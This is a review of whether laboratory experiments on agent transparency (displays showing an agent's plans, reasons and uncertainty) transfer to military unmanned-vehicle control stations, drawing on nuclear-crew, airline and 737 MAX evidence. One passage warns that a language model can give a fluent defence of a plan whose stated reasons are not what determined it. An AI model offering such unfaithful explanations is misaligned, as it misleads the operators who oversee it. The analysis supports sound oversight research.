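# Do laboratory findings on agent transparency hold in operational military control stations?

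## What do laboratory studies of agent transparency claim, and what would transfer mean?

Agent transparency means showing the person who supervises a piece of software what the software is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Armed forces are particularly interested in it because they would like one operator to direct several unmanned vehicles at once. That is only practical if software does much of the planning, and an operator who cannot tell why the software chose a plan has little basis for deciding whether to follow it. Since about 2014, researchers have run experiments, mostly with students and other novices in short simulations, that varied how much of the software's reasoning people saw. Participants generally made better decisions when they saw more of it. To judge whether military crews would too, on long shifts, under stress and over unreliable data links, we first need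 to know what the experiments measured.

### The control station and the agent in it

A control station, which military documents often call a "ground control station", consists of the consoles, displays and software that a crew uses to direct unmanned air, ground or sea vehicles. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the vehicles. With little automation, the operator steers a vehicle or enters its route point by point while watching a map, a camera feed and readings such as fuel level.

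An agent is software that takes over part of this work by planning, recommending or acting with some independence on the operator's behalf. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, an overview of research on people who work with autonomous systems, describes IMPACT, a platform US Air Force researchers have used to study how one operator can manage several vehicles. The operator calls a "play", which is a brief statement of what should happen, such as searching a stretch of coast. The agents work out which vehicles could do it and how, and the operator reviews the options and picks one. The operator can change any part of a play while it runs, and the agents then reassign vehicles accordingly. The agents can also have the authority to respond to certain events on their own.

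Experimenters have most often used the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model divides what a display can show about an agent into three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent took into account, such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 is the agent's projection of the likely consequences and the chance of success, and how uncertain these projections are. The levels follow the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which are an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not require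 a display to show the lower levels whenever it shows a higher one. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

The two main errors an operator can make with an agent's recommendation are rejecting a good plan, which researchers call disuse, and accepting a bad one, which they call misuse. In a less discussed error, the operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad plan. A transparent display should reduce all three. Chen and colleagues state that it need not raise trust, because an operator who sees that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Their goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's actual reliability. An experiment therefore has to include wrong recommendations as well as right ones. If the agent were always right, a display that merely made it more persuasive would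 look like a success.

### One experiment in detail

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports what is probably the most useful experiment to know in detail ("UxV" stands for an unmanned vehicle of any type). Participants played an operator defending a base with air, ground and sea vehicles. For every mission the agent offered its first-choice and second-choice plans, and the participant either accepted the first or rejected it for the second. Each participant completed 24 missions in three blocks of eight, with a different display in each block.

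The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in a block because its plan did not reflect outside information, such as patrol reports or news of what the commander wanted. Before each mission, the participant watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages of this kind, two of which were relevant to the task. The participant therefore already had the information missing from the agent's plan, and had to notice that the plan did not fit it.

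*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the three displays and gives the rates of correct decisions. The review reports gains over the plainest display, whose rates can be found by subtraction.

| Display | What the participant saw | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
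|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | A bare instruction, such as a sector search by a particular boat | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | The same, plus a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed, coverage and vehicle capability | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | The same, plus faded wedges and icons for doubtful items and a line of text, such as a warning that fog might affect speed in an unknown way | 89% | 81% |

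Showing the reasons helped participants both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Adding the uncertainty significantly improved only the rejection of wrong plans, which rose from 67% to 81%. Acceptance of correct plans rose from 87% to 89%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern makes sense because a display of doubts gives the operator something to object to. Even with the fullest display, participants accepted about one wrong plan in five.

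An operator who accepted every recommendation without looking would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%. Weighting the two rates by how often right and wrong recommendations came up gives participants an overall accuracy of about 68% with the plan alone, 80% with reasons and 86% with uncertainty as well. Participants therefore improved on the agent's accuracy only a little with the plainest display, but a good deal with the fullest. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so the rates in the right-hand column are based on very few decisions per participant.

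Trust also rose, though less consistently than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants gave higher trust ratings to how the agent suggested and made decisions with the fullest display than with the plan alone, and ratings for the middle display did not differ from either. Their trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ between displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this, because the information behind the recommendations was always accurate, even when a recommendation was wrong. Participants found the interface more usable when it showed the agent's reasons, and adding information about uncertainty made no further difference.

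In the experiment's most attractive result, participants did not rate their workload (the mental effort a task demands) any higher with the fuller displays, objective measures of workload showed no rise, and decisions took no longer. Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency had brought its benefits without adding to workload or decision time, in contrast to some earlier research. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support, because failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. A participant with time to spare can also read an extra text box without noticing the effort. Bhaskara noted the following year that whether time pressure or additional work would spoil the effect was still a question for future research.

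Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, about half of them military, and found an overall trend towards benefit from transparency. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the explanations into the main display.

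### Four questions about transfer

Transfer means that an experimental finding holds for people, tasks and conditions other than those in the experiment; researchers also call this external validity. A finding like the one in the table contains several claims, and some could hold in a control station while others fail. It helps to ask separately whether the effect's direction, size, drawbacks and mechanism stay the same.

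The weakest requirement for transfer is that the effect keeps its direction, meaning that the display still helps. Even in the laboratory, more transparency has not always helped. In a convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, an agent recommended changes of route. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog in the area. The improvement disappeared when the agent also gave the age of the report, although this information was true and apparently relevant. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 undergraduates each chose vehicles for 200 missions. A more transparent display made their use of the agent's advice more accurate, but information about the agent's confidence did not. In the base-defence experiment, by contrast, displaying uncertainty produced a large gain. Differences in how the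 two displays expressed doubt may or may not explain the conflicting results.

Requiring the size of an effect to transfer is a stronger demand. Researchers often standardise the size by dividing the difference between two averages by a measure of how much scores vary. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, another experiment on choosing unmanned vehicles, used a value of 0.43 from its research group's earlier studies to calculate how many participants it needed, and treated this as a small to medium effect. Such a value is useful for planning experiments but is a poor basis for deciding what to install, because it leaves out how often the agent errs and the consequences of an error.

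An invented example shows the gap. Suppose a crew receives 20 recommendations per shift from an agent that is wrong once in a hundred times. The crew is experienced and catches 90% of the wrong plans without any explanation. A new display raises this to 92%. The direction has held. But over 250 shifts the crew sees 5,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the display lets it catch one more of them. If reading each explanation takes five seconds, the crew has spent nearly seven hours reading for the sake of that one catch. Where a wrong plan means a detour and some wasted fuel, the improvement is real and too small to matter. (Where a wrong plan means a strike on the wrong building, the same improvement could be well worth having, so no fixed threshold will do.)

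The example also involves drawbacks, which can change even if the benefit does not. Laboratory findings on these drawbacks are mixed but fairly reassuring. Only two of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found that transparency increased workload. Where participants had to answer an agent's proposals, one experiment found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also concluded that more transparency need not mean more workload. However, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a test of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, found that people seemed to consider the interface less usable once it showed uncertainty, although they performed better with it. An operator will put up with a disliked display for an hour in a laboratory,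 but may well turn it off if it is on the console every day and the station allows that.

The experiments provide the least evidence about mechanism, meaning why the display works. The usual explanation is that the display helps operators understand the agent, which leads them to trust it to the right degree and therefore to accept and reject the right plans. Bhaskara points out that this chain was mostly assumed. Only one of the five studies in that review measured situation awareness. It found that understanding was best when the display included predicted outcomes, and that adding information about uncertainty had no clear advantage. None of the studies tested whether participants had an accurate picture of how the agent worked.

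A rival explanation fits the base-defence results about as well. A text box showing which vehicle is faster and which covers more ground explains the agent, but operators also learn about the task from it. Novices may do better because the box gives them facts that a professional would already know, in which case most of the benefit would vanish for an experienced crew. On the usual account, an experienced crew should benefit too, because experience with vehicles is not the same as insight into a particular piece of software. The percentages in the table cannot distinguish between these explanations. To predict whether the benefit would transfer outside the laboratory, we would need to know its cause and check whether that cause is present in the new setting.

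### Transfer to what?

Transfer across people mainly means that a finding from novices also holds for professionals. Transfer across tasks means that a finding from the experimental task also holds for the tasks that fill an operator's shift. The task may matter, because Van de Merwe and colleagues found the clearest benefit where people responded to an agent's proposals, or supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary. The results were unclear where people only monitored an agent, and hardly any of those experiments measured performance. A result about choosing between two plans is therefore weak evidence about an operator who watches a vehicle follow its route for hours.

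Transfer across conditions involves the same person and task under different circumstances: shift length, stress, other demands on attention, and data link latency (the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance at the control station).

Whether a finding transfers also depends on the agent. One factor is the agent's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are correct. The agent in the base-defence experiment was wrong 37.5% of the time, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. People who work with an agent that errs once in a hundred times may stop reading its explanations and miss the rare error. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* shows how to study the effect of reliability directly. The experimenters divided 193 participants into four groups, so that a more and a less reliable agent each appeared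 with a more and a less transparent display. Experiments with nuclear control-room operators suggest that whether transparency helps can also depend on the kind of agent. Agents differ, too, in whether their explanations are true. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants could rely on everything the display showed about the agent's reasons. An agent in the field that misreads a sensor will offer a clear explanation of a plan based on a mistake, and the operator may find that plan harder to reject than one with no explanation.

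Moving a transparent display from the laboratory to a working control station changes the people, the task, the conditions and the agent at once. An experiment that changes only one of these, for example by testing professionals in a quiet simulator, can rule out one reason the findings might not transfer. It cannot show how the changes act together, and there is no reason to expect their effects to add up. For example, a tired expert with a nearly perfect agent may read explanations less than either the tiredness or the agent's reliability alone would suggest.

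## How closely do the participants, sessions and agents in the experiments resemble real operations?

Most experiments on agent transparency have a military setting, but hardly any have had military participants. Of the 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, nine were about military tasks, mainly directing drones and supporting ground troops. Twelve tested people with no expertise in the task, typically students or local residents who took part for course credit or cash. Only four tested subject-matter experts, meaning people who do the task, or a similar one, professionally. One of these used licensed nuclear control-room operators and another used airline pilots. The other two, which the review also counts as expert studies, used car drivers who only had to watch a self-driving car. The remaining paper did not state who took part.

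None of the expert groups was military, so at most one of the nine military experiments could have tested serving operators, and only if it was the one that did not describe its participants. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The review stops at January 2021, but the later experiments discussed below also used students or people recruited online.

Whether students can stand in for operators depends on how the differences between them affect the result. Some differences probably make a transparent display look better than it would on duty, while others make it look worse.

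### Five experiments compared

Of the five experiments, the convoy experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gave participants the busiest job. They judged the agent's proposed route changes, watched camera feeds for threats and received a text message about every 30 seconds. The agent proposed six changes per mission, two of them wrong. Students in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) had a much quieter task. They played a soldier who watches a ground robot's icon move along a route and answers questions about it.

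Two experiments were run online with simplified naval tasks. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), Patton, Wickens and colleagues asked people to identify which of six ships was stalking theirs, while an aid highlighted the most likely one. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had undergraduates steer to avoid an approaching ship, while an aid advised which way to turn. In a third study, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission.

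| Experiment | Participants | Training | Session | Agent's reliability | What an error cost the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | 60 students and local residents | About 1.5 hours | About 2 hours, straight after training | 66% | Nothing; flat hourly pay or course credit |
| Boyce and colleagues | 45 college students | About 45 minutes | About 2 hours, including training | No recommendations to judge | Nothing; flat hourly pay |
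| Patton and colleagues | 126 people recruited online | 3 practice trials | About 45 minutes | 87% on average | No "correct" message |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 72 psychology undergraduates | Instructions before the task | About 45 minutes, on their own computers | 87.5% of advice to turn | A lower score on the screen |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency* | 73 undergraduates, then 88 others | A 25-minute presentation and 20 practice missions, then instruction on the agent | 2.5 hours in all | 80% | A smaller bonus (at most 30 Australian dollars) |

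Every participant in the studies in the table learned and completed the task in a single visit. A crew member works at the same station for months or years, and by the end of the first week has probably spent more time with its displays than any participant spent with the experimental ones.

### What inexperience does to the result

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* shows unfinished learning most clearly, partly because the results were not what the researchers had hoped for. The study tested whether people would use an agent's advice better if they could call up a fuller display only when they wanted it. For each mission, participants weighed fuel, travel time and the risk of discovery, then accepted or rejected the agent's choice of vehicle. The plain display showed how much weight the agent gave each factor. The fuller one added bar graphs of the agent's scores for each vehicle.

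Participants who could choose called up the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve of the 73 people in the first experiment never asked for it, nor did 21 of the 88 in the second. Having the choice did not make them more accurate. Even when the fuller display was always on, it did not significantly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the same research group had found that benefit in earlier studies. The researchers suspected two changes they had made in the first experiment, a six-second preview of each mission and a random mixture of plain and full displays, and removed both for the second. The result was closer to the earlier ones but still not significant.

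Participants were also still improving when the sessions ended. In the second experiment, each person completed three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, people with the fuller display did no better than those with the plain one, but in the third, those who had the fuller display in that block were better at telling right advice from wrong and made correct decisions faster. These comparisons are only tentative evidence because they involve about 30 people per group. If the pattern is real, people need a couple of hours to learn to read such a display, and short experiments understate what a crew would gain from it.

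Inexperience can also inflate the benefit of transparency. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, participants saw the hazards on the current route but had no information about the alternative. Access to the agent's reasons cut the average number of wrong suggestions they accepted from 3.25 out of six to 1.14. In the second experiment, participants could also see the hazards on the alternative route, and access to the agent's reasons had little effect on that number. People who already know the situation seem to have less use for the agent's reasons, and an experienced crew will often know it from maps, briefings and recent flights over the same area.

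Most participants are new to both the display and the task. These two kinds of inexperience have opposite effects, and the averages do not show which effect was stronger.

### Weak motives, cheap errors and missing colleagues

Three of the 76 people Wright and colleagues recruited for their first experiment fell asleep during the session. Boyce and colleagues set up a camera to check whether anyone fell asleep. Excluding participants who fall asleep from the analysis is sensible in an experiment, but in a control station a drowsy operator's decisions still take effect.

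Low motivation does not fully explain why participants identified the hostile ship no more accurately when Patton and colleagues added a sentence giving the reason for the aid's suspicion. Low motivation would normally shrink the effect of a display because an explanation cannot help someone who ignores it, but these participants seem to have read the sentence. They paused for 2.3 seconds on the move when it first appeared, against 1.7 seconds on the move before. They also rated their trust in the aid higher than the group without the sentence did.

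Researchers have tried to imitate high stakes with money, but losing a few dollars is evidently an unreliable substitute for danger. In the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a red label marked some missions as high-risk, and a mistake on those missions took more off the participant's bonus. The label had no effect on how accurately participants used the advice or how often they asked for the fuller display. In an earlier study by the same group, however, the same method made people check advice more and reject more of the wrong advice.

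The lack of real stakes also means that, in most of these tasks, wrongly accepting advice has about the same consequences for the participant as wrongly rejecting it. In operations the consequences can be very unequal. Rejecting a good route may lose ten minutes, whereas accepting a bad one may lose the aircraft. This difference matters when interpreting the Western Australian group's pooled analysis of six of its experiments, including the two disappointing ones. On average, the fuller display improved accuracy and made correct decisions faster. But accuracy improved because participants accepted more of the right advice. They did not reliably reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the agent in general.

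In the base-defence experiment by Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, the largest gain was in rejecting wrong plans. If the pooled result is the better guide, the display would do little to protect an operator who mainly fears the rare disastrous recommendation, even though average scores rose in the laboratory.

Most participants also had a single task and worked alone. Wright and colleagues were more realistic than most in giving their participants several tasks, since they had to spot threats and answer messages as well. But once a participant acknowledged a suggested change of route, the simulation stopped until they had decided, so reading the explanation took no time away from the cameras. An operator whose vehicles keep moving has to look away from something else to read.

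Participants in all five experiments worked without a fellow crew member, and the commander in the convoy task communicated only by text. A second crew member might spot errors that the first one missed, which would leave less for the display to add. Two people reading the same persuasive explanation might also reassure each other. A commander who asks why the crew overruled the software would give the crew a reason either to study the explanation or to accept the plan and avoid the conversation. These experiments give no basis for estimating how strong these influences are.

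### How often is the agent wrong?

The biggest difference between the experiments and real operations may be how often participants met an error. A hypothetical comparison illustrates the size of this difference. All its numbers are assumed, although those for the laboratory are typical.

A participant who judges 60 recommendations from an agent that is right 80% of the time would see 12 wrong ones in one sitting. An operator who receives 50 recommendations per shift from an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 would see one wrong recommendation every 20 shifts on average, or about one a month. The chance of any error in the operator's first 60 recommendations is about 6%. The operator would have to work about 240 shifts, or roughly a year, to see 12 errors.

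Participants and operators have good reason to behave differently. A participant finds an error in one check out of five, so checking is worthwhile, and a dozen errors are enough to learn what an error looks like. Several of these experiments also told participants after each trial how they had done. An operator's checks turn up nothing week after week, and operators often cannot find out whether a plan they rejected would have worked. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the general problem as the "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice critical information and to step in effectively when the automation fails. An explanatory display is meant to ease this problem, but it can do so only if the operator is still reading it when an error occurs, and a participant's vigilance over 60 trials is poor evidence that the operator will be.

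Experimenters choose an aid's reliability knowing that it affects how participants behave. Pharmer and colleagues write that they chose 87.5% somewhat arbitrarily, wanting an aid good enough that participants would not ignore it but imperfect enough that they would not rely on it too much. This is reasonable for an experiment on how people weigh advice, but the choice was meant to prevent over-reliance, which is one of the main dangers in real operations.

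Experimenters also have a practical reason to make errors frequent. If an agent errs once in 1,000 recommendations and each recommendation takes 30 seconds, showing one participant 12 errors would take 100 hours. A shorter experiment could give each participant a long run of correct recommendations followed by one wrong one, then compare how many people in each group catch the error. If the displays differed as much as the plainest and fullest did in the base-defence experiment, about 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Even so, an hour of correct advice would only partly reproduce the experience of receiving it for a month.

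The comparison assumes that errors occur singly and at random, which may well be false. A real agent could be right for months and then wrong ten times in an afternoon because its map is out of date or an enemy is feeding it false signals. Its reliability that afternoon might be lower than in any of these experiments. The crew would also be working with habits formed over the previous months, which no participant had time to develop.

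### Explanations that the experimenter wrote

In most of these experiments, the researcher decides in advance which of the agent's recommendations will be wrong and why, then builds a display to match. The displayed reasons therefore accurately describe how the "agent" reached its advice, even when they are wrong about the world.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, when the agent gave wrong advice, it had left out a condition such as rain on a vehicle's path, miscalculated the effect of one, or both. The fuller display omitted a left-out condition from the bar graph but still showed its symbol on the map. It showed a miscalculated effect on the graph with the wrong number beside it. Participants could therefore always find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. The researchers also put small, harmless errors in some correct recommendations so that participants could not simply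 reject advice as soon as they spotted something odd.

Operators in the field lack two guarantees that participants in the experiments have. If the map and the agent's reasoning both draw on the same faulty sensor, they may contain the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it. The explanation may also not describe the agent's actual reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that agents built on neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, are hard to interpret. Whoever designs a display for such an agent still has to produce reasons for it to show, and those reasons may be a plausible simplification.

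The gap could be widest with a language model, which can write a fluent defence of any plan, with no guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the plan. One way to check is to change a fact that the explanation cites as decisive and see whether the plan changes too. If the explanation cites fog in the south as the reason for taking the northern route, removing the fog should at least sometimes switch the plan to the southern route. Experiments with scripted agents do not need this check, so they cannot show how operators perform with explanations that fail it.

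A script can also make a display less informative than it looks. Pharmer and colleagues showed half of the 56 students in their second experiment how confident the aid was in its advice. The aid displayed 65 to 69% confidence on the hardest problems, where it was right 59% of the time; 70 to 74% on the moderate ones, where it was right 73% of the time; and 75 to 80% on the easiest, where it was always right. Displayed confidence rose with accuracy, but it covered a range of only 15 percentage points while accuracy covered 41. Students who saw the confidence figures followed the aid's advice to turn about as often as those who did not (75% against 72%). The researchers report no benefit from displaying confidence, but figures that matched the aid's accuracy more closely might have helped.

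### The case for testing students anyway

Control is one good reason for researchers to use novices. Patton and colleagues randomly assigned people to use an aid with or without an explanation, so when trust rose and accuracy did not, they could attribute the difference in trust to the explanation. If an air force tested a new display by installing it at one base, differences in crews, missions, weather and probably commanders could also affect the results.

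Then there are the numbers. The Western Australian group calculated that 73 participants would give it a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size it had seen before. With ten participants, the smallest sample in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the same calculation gives a chance of a little under one in four. Ten pilots in an excellent simulator could easily show no benefit from a display that really does help them. (A larger sample protects only against chance, of course. A thousand students are no more like a crew than seventy are.)

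The most important part of the defence is that many of the experiments test an idea about how people use information, and do not try to estimate how many errors a display would prevent in service. If a theory is that people always make better decisions when they see an agent's reasons, it applies to students too, so one well-run experiment in which students do not is enough to refute it. A positive result with students can show that an explanation is able to improve decisions, which is worth knowing before paying for a trial with crews.

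This defence is sound, but it applies only to conclusions of the same kind, and researchers sometimes draw others. Boyce and colleagues found no significant differences between displays on individual situation awareness questions, and the group with the fullest display had the lowest average on the combined measure, by a small margin. With 15 students in each group, only a large difference was likely to be significant. The report's summary nevertheless concludes that the research shows the potential of such displays "to improve Soldier trust and situation awareness".

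## Do the findings hold when trained professionals take part?

Testing professionals can show whether students' inexperience inflates or hides the benefit of a transparent display. Few researchers have tested professionals, and hardly any have tested serving military crews. The best substitutes are nuclear plant operators, who hold licences, work in crews and take their examinations in plant simulators. Airline pilots, ships' navigators and fighter pilots have also taken part in relevant experiments.

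### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments with licensed operating crews. All three used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant.

In the first two experiments, the displays showed automation that works on individual parts of the plant. This includes controllers, which hold a quantity such as a water level near its target, and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. Such automation is easy to overlook. For example, an operator who tries to start a pump may not realise that an interlock is blocking it. Crews appeared to perform better when they could see what this automation was doing.

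The third experiment tested automation closer to what this report calls an agent. The automation carried out the plant's procedures, the step-by-step instructions that operators normally follow themselves, and showed its activity on dedicated displays. The earlier benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency seems to work for component-level automation, and that designers should be cautious about assuming it also works for agents.

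Transparency may have hindered operators in the third experiment, not just failed to help them. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) warned in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a later report for the US Department of Energy, that visible automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Their evidence is a 2009 simulator experiment, and they refer readers to the 2019 paper for it. This is probably the third experiment, since the results of the other two favoured transparency.

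The experiment with the procedure agent is the least encouraging of the three, but it is also the most relevant to control stations, because an agent that plans routes for several vehicles is more like the procedure agent than like an interlock. How much the result should concern a designer depends on why the benefit disappeared, and there are at least four possible explanations.

One possible explanation is the type of automation. An interlock is either blocking an action or not, usually for a reason that can be stated in a few words. An agent halfway through a long procedure has a history, a current step and a plan, and a display of all three takes time to read. If this is the explanation, the problem will occur in any control station that uses agents.

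Where the information appeared may also have mattered. A display can show the state of an interlock beside the pump it controls, whereas crews had to look away from the plant to read a separate agent display. In the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022, results depended on how well designers had built explanations into the main display. If placement was the reason, that would be good news, because moving information around a screen is much easier than changing the nature of the agent.

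The crew's job also changed, because operators mostly watch once an agent carries out the procedures. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which reports the experiment with 131 undergraduates, concludes from the nuclear work that making a whole work system transparent can alter operators' roles, the division of tasks and teamwork, with unexpected effects on performance. The paper also notes that professionals in realistic studies often supervise or monitor automation, whereas students in most laboratory tasks respond to a series of isolated proposals.

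Chance could also explain why a study with real crews finds no benefit. The analysis counts a crew that works together as one unit, however many people are in it, and crews are expensive, so an experiment can easily have too few of them to detect a real benefit. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results from crews who were overloaded and distracted.

The third experiment differed from the others in type of automation, display and crew role, so it does not show which difference mattered. Role and type of automation would be hard to separate, because crews become monitors when an agent takes over the procedures. Researchers could test display placement more easily by keeping the agent and the crew's duties the same and showing the same information either on a separate screen or beside the equipment it concerns. If crews did better with the information beside the equipment, the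 2019 result would mainly reflect screen design.

Skraaning and colleagues also considered it premature to treat the SAT model as validated by the laboratory evidence. In the studies they assessed, decisions only sometimes improved from level to level as the model predicts, and effects on situation awareness were weak or absent. Designers had interpreted the levels differently, even within the research laboratory that proposed the model, so two displays with the same label could differ in content.

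A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Sargent and colleagues is more favourable. As Pharmer and colleagues summarise it, transparency brought a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed and better situation awareness. Both assessments could be right, because displays can help on average even if nobody can predict which ones will. For a team building one display for one control station, predicting whether that display will help matters more than knowing the average effect.

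### Hidden automation in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two airline accidents provide different evidence, from trained crews in real danger. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, and mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle.

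Boeing wanted the new aircraft to feel like the old one, and treated MCAS as something pilots would never have to deal with. Neither the crew manual nor the training for pilots moving over from earlier models mentioned it. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The pilots struggled to counter a system whose activity they could not see, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

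Skraaning and colleagues use the accidents to contrast two engineering meanings of transparency. In the sense used in this report, automation is transparent when operators can see into it. Engineers also call automation transparent when operators can focus on the task without noticing the automation. Boeing deliberately chose this second kind. Its designers had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure indicator of a related system. Meeting minutes also show concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training.

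The accidents are limited evidence for transparent displays because no comparable crews flew with a faulty MCAS and a display that revealed it. Several other things also went wrong. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that hidden automation might have been safe enough if MCAS had compared several sensors, if sensor maintenance had been less prone to failure, and if the cockpit had not overloaded pilots during the emergency. They also cite electronic stability control in cars as hidden automation that works well. It corrects skids without giving the driver an explanation, and it saves thousands of lives a year.

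The accidents fit the first two nuclear experiments better than they fit the case for agents that explain themselves. MCAS was a small automatic function acting on one part of the aircraft. The pilots lacked the simplest information in the SAT model, that the function existed and was active. Explaining the function's actions as well might have helped less than one would hope, because the explanation would have been based on data from the same faulty sensor.

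*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a journal article on the same case, observes that the literature had lacked accounts of how working crews fared with intelligent automation. A case involving one badly designed function does not fill that gap, but it makes it hard to defend giving operators no sign that an agent is changing a vehicle's course.

### Pilots who were right to agree

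The Western Australian group is more optimistic about the research with professionals. Its paper *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes four studies of experts in more realistic tasks as generally favourable to transparency. One is the nuclear paper, where two of the three experiments were favourable. The others concern car drivers, ships' navigators and airline pilots.

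The driving study, *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles*, offers little support for the argument because ordinary drivers are experts at driving but not at supervising an automated car. Its 45 participants tried five augmented-reality displays designed to show what a highly automated car was doing.

Navigators are a better match. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The Western Australian group cites research on ship navigation as evidence for transparency, but also as a reason for caution about using transparent displays when decisions are urgent.

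The airline study is the most useful of the three for control stations. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues seated 12 airline pilots at a prototype NASA ground station. All but one had flown more than 10,000 hours, and two-thirds had some military flying experience. Each played a "super dispatcher", a ground operator who would help aircraft with reduced crews in an emergency. The Western Australian group mistakenly describes the study as a soldier-manoeuvring task.

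The task resembled one operator directing several drones. In each of six scenarios, the pilot had to find somewhere to land six aircraft under time pressure. An automated planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. The simplest display showed the recommendation with basic facts such as runway length and distance. A second version added the planner's estimate of success, such as a 55% chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. The fullest version also showed reasons, such as the weather along the route or runway conditions. With every version, pilots could look up the data behind the recommendation and ask about other airports.

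In a study by Sadler and colleagues, pilots trusted the planner more and were more likely to follow its recommendations when it gave more explanation. They also checked the underlying data less and explored fewer alternatives. The researchers interpreted these results as confirmation that transparency helps people rely on automation.

That conclusion needs a large qualification, because the planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best. That option had an 80 to 100% chance of success for three aircraft in each scenario and only a 40 to 65% chance for the other three, but every alternative was worse by the planner's calculation. A pilot who always agreed would therefore have done perfectly by that standard, and checking could only slow the pilot down. If the planner had sometimes overlooked a storm, the drop in checking might have been the study's most alarming result.

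The experiment shows that a display can make very experienced people more inclined to agree with an agent, which matches the laboratory evidence. In the meta-analysis that Pharmer and colleagues cite, transparency increased dependence on automation, and the students in the Western Australian experiments also became more inclined to agree. The experiment with professionals could not test whether an explanation also helps them catch an agent's wrong recommendations.

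The pilots verified recommendations more often for risky landings than for safe ones, whereas the "high-risk" label in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* had no such effect on students. The pilots could recognise a dangerous landing from the weather and the runway, and most had probably worried about real ones. Professionals may therefore know which recommendations to check without much help from the display, at least when the danger comes from the situation. This knowledge would not help when an error inside the agent makes a bad plan look safe, because the pilot would not sense any danger.

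### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers disagree about a related laboratory finding that bears on how much professionals need explanations. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies in 2014 and concluded that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack" model, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. People often propose transparent displays to limit the harm when automation fails.

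Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model with licensed nuclear crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, although the model had predicted it would fall. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

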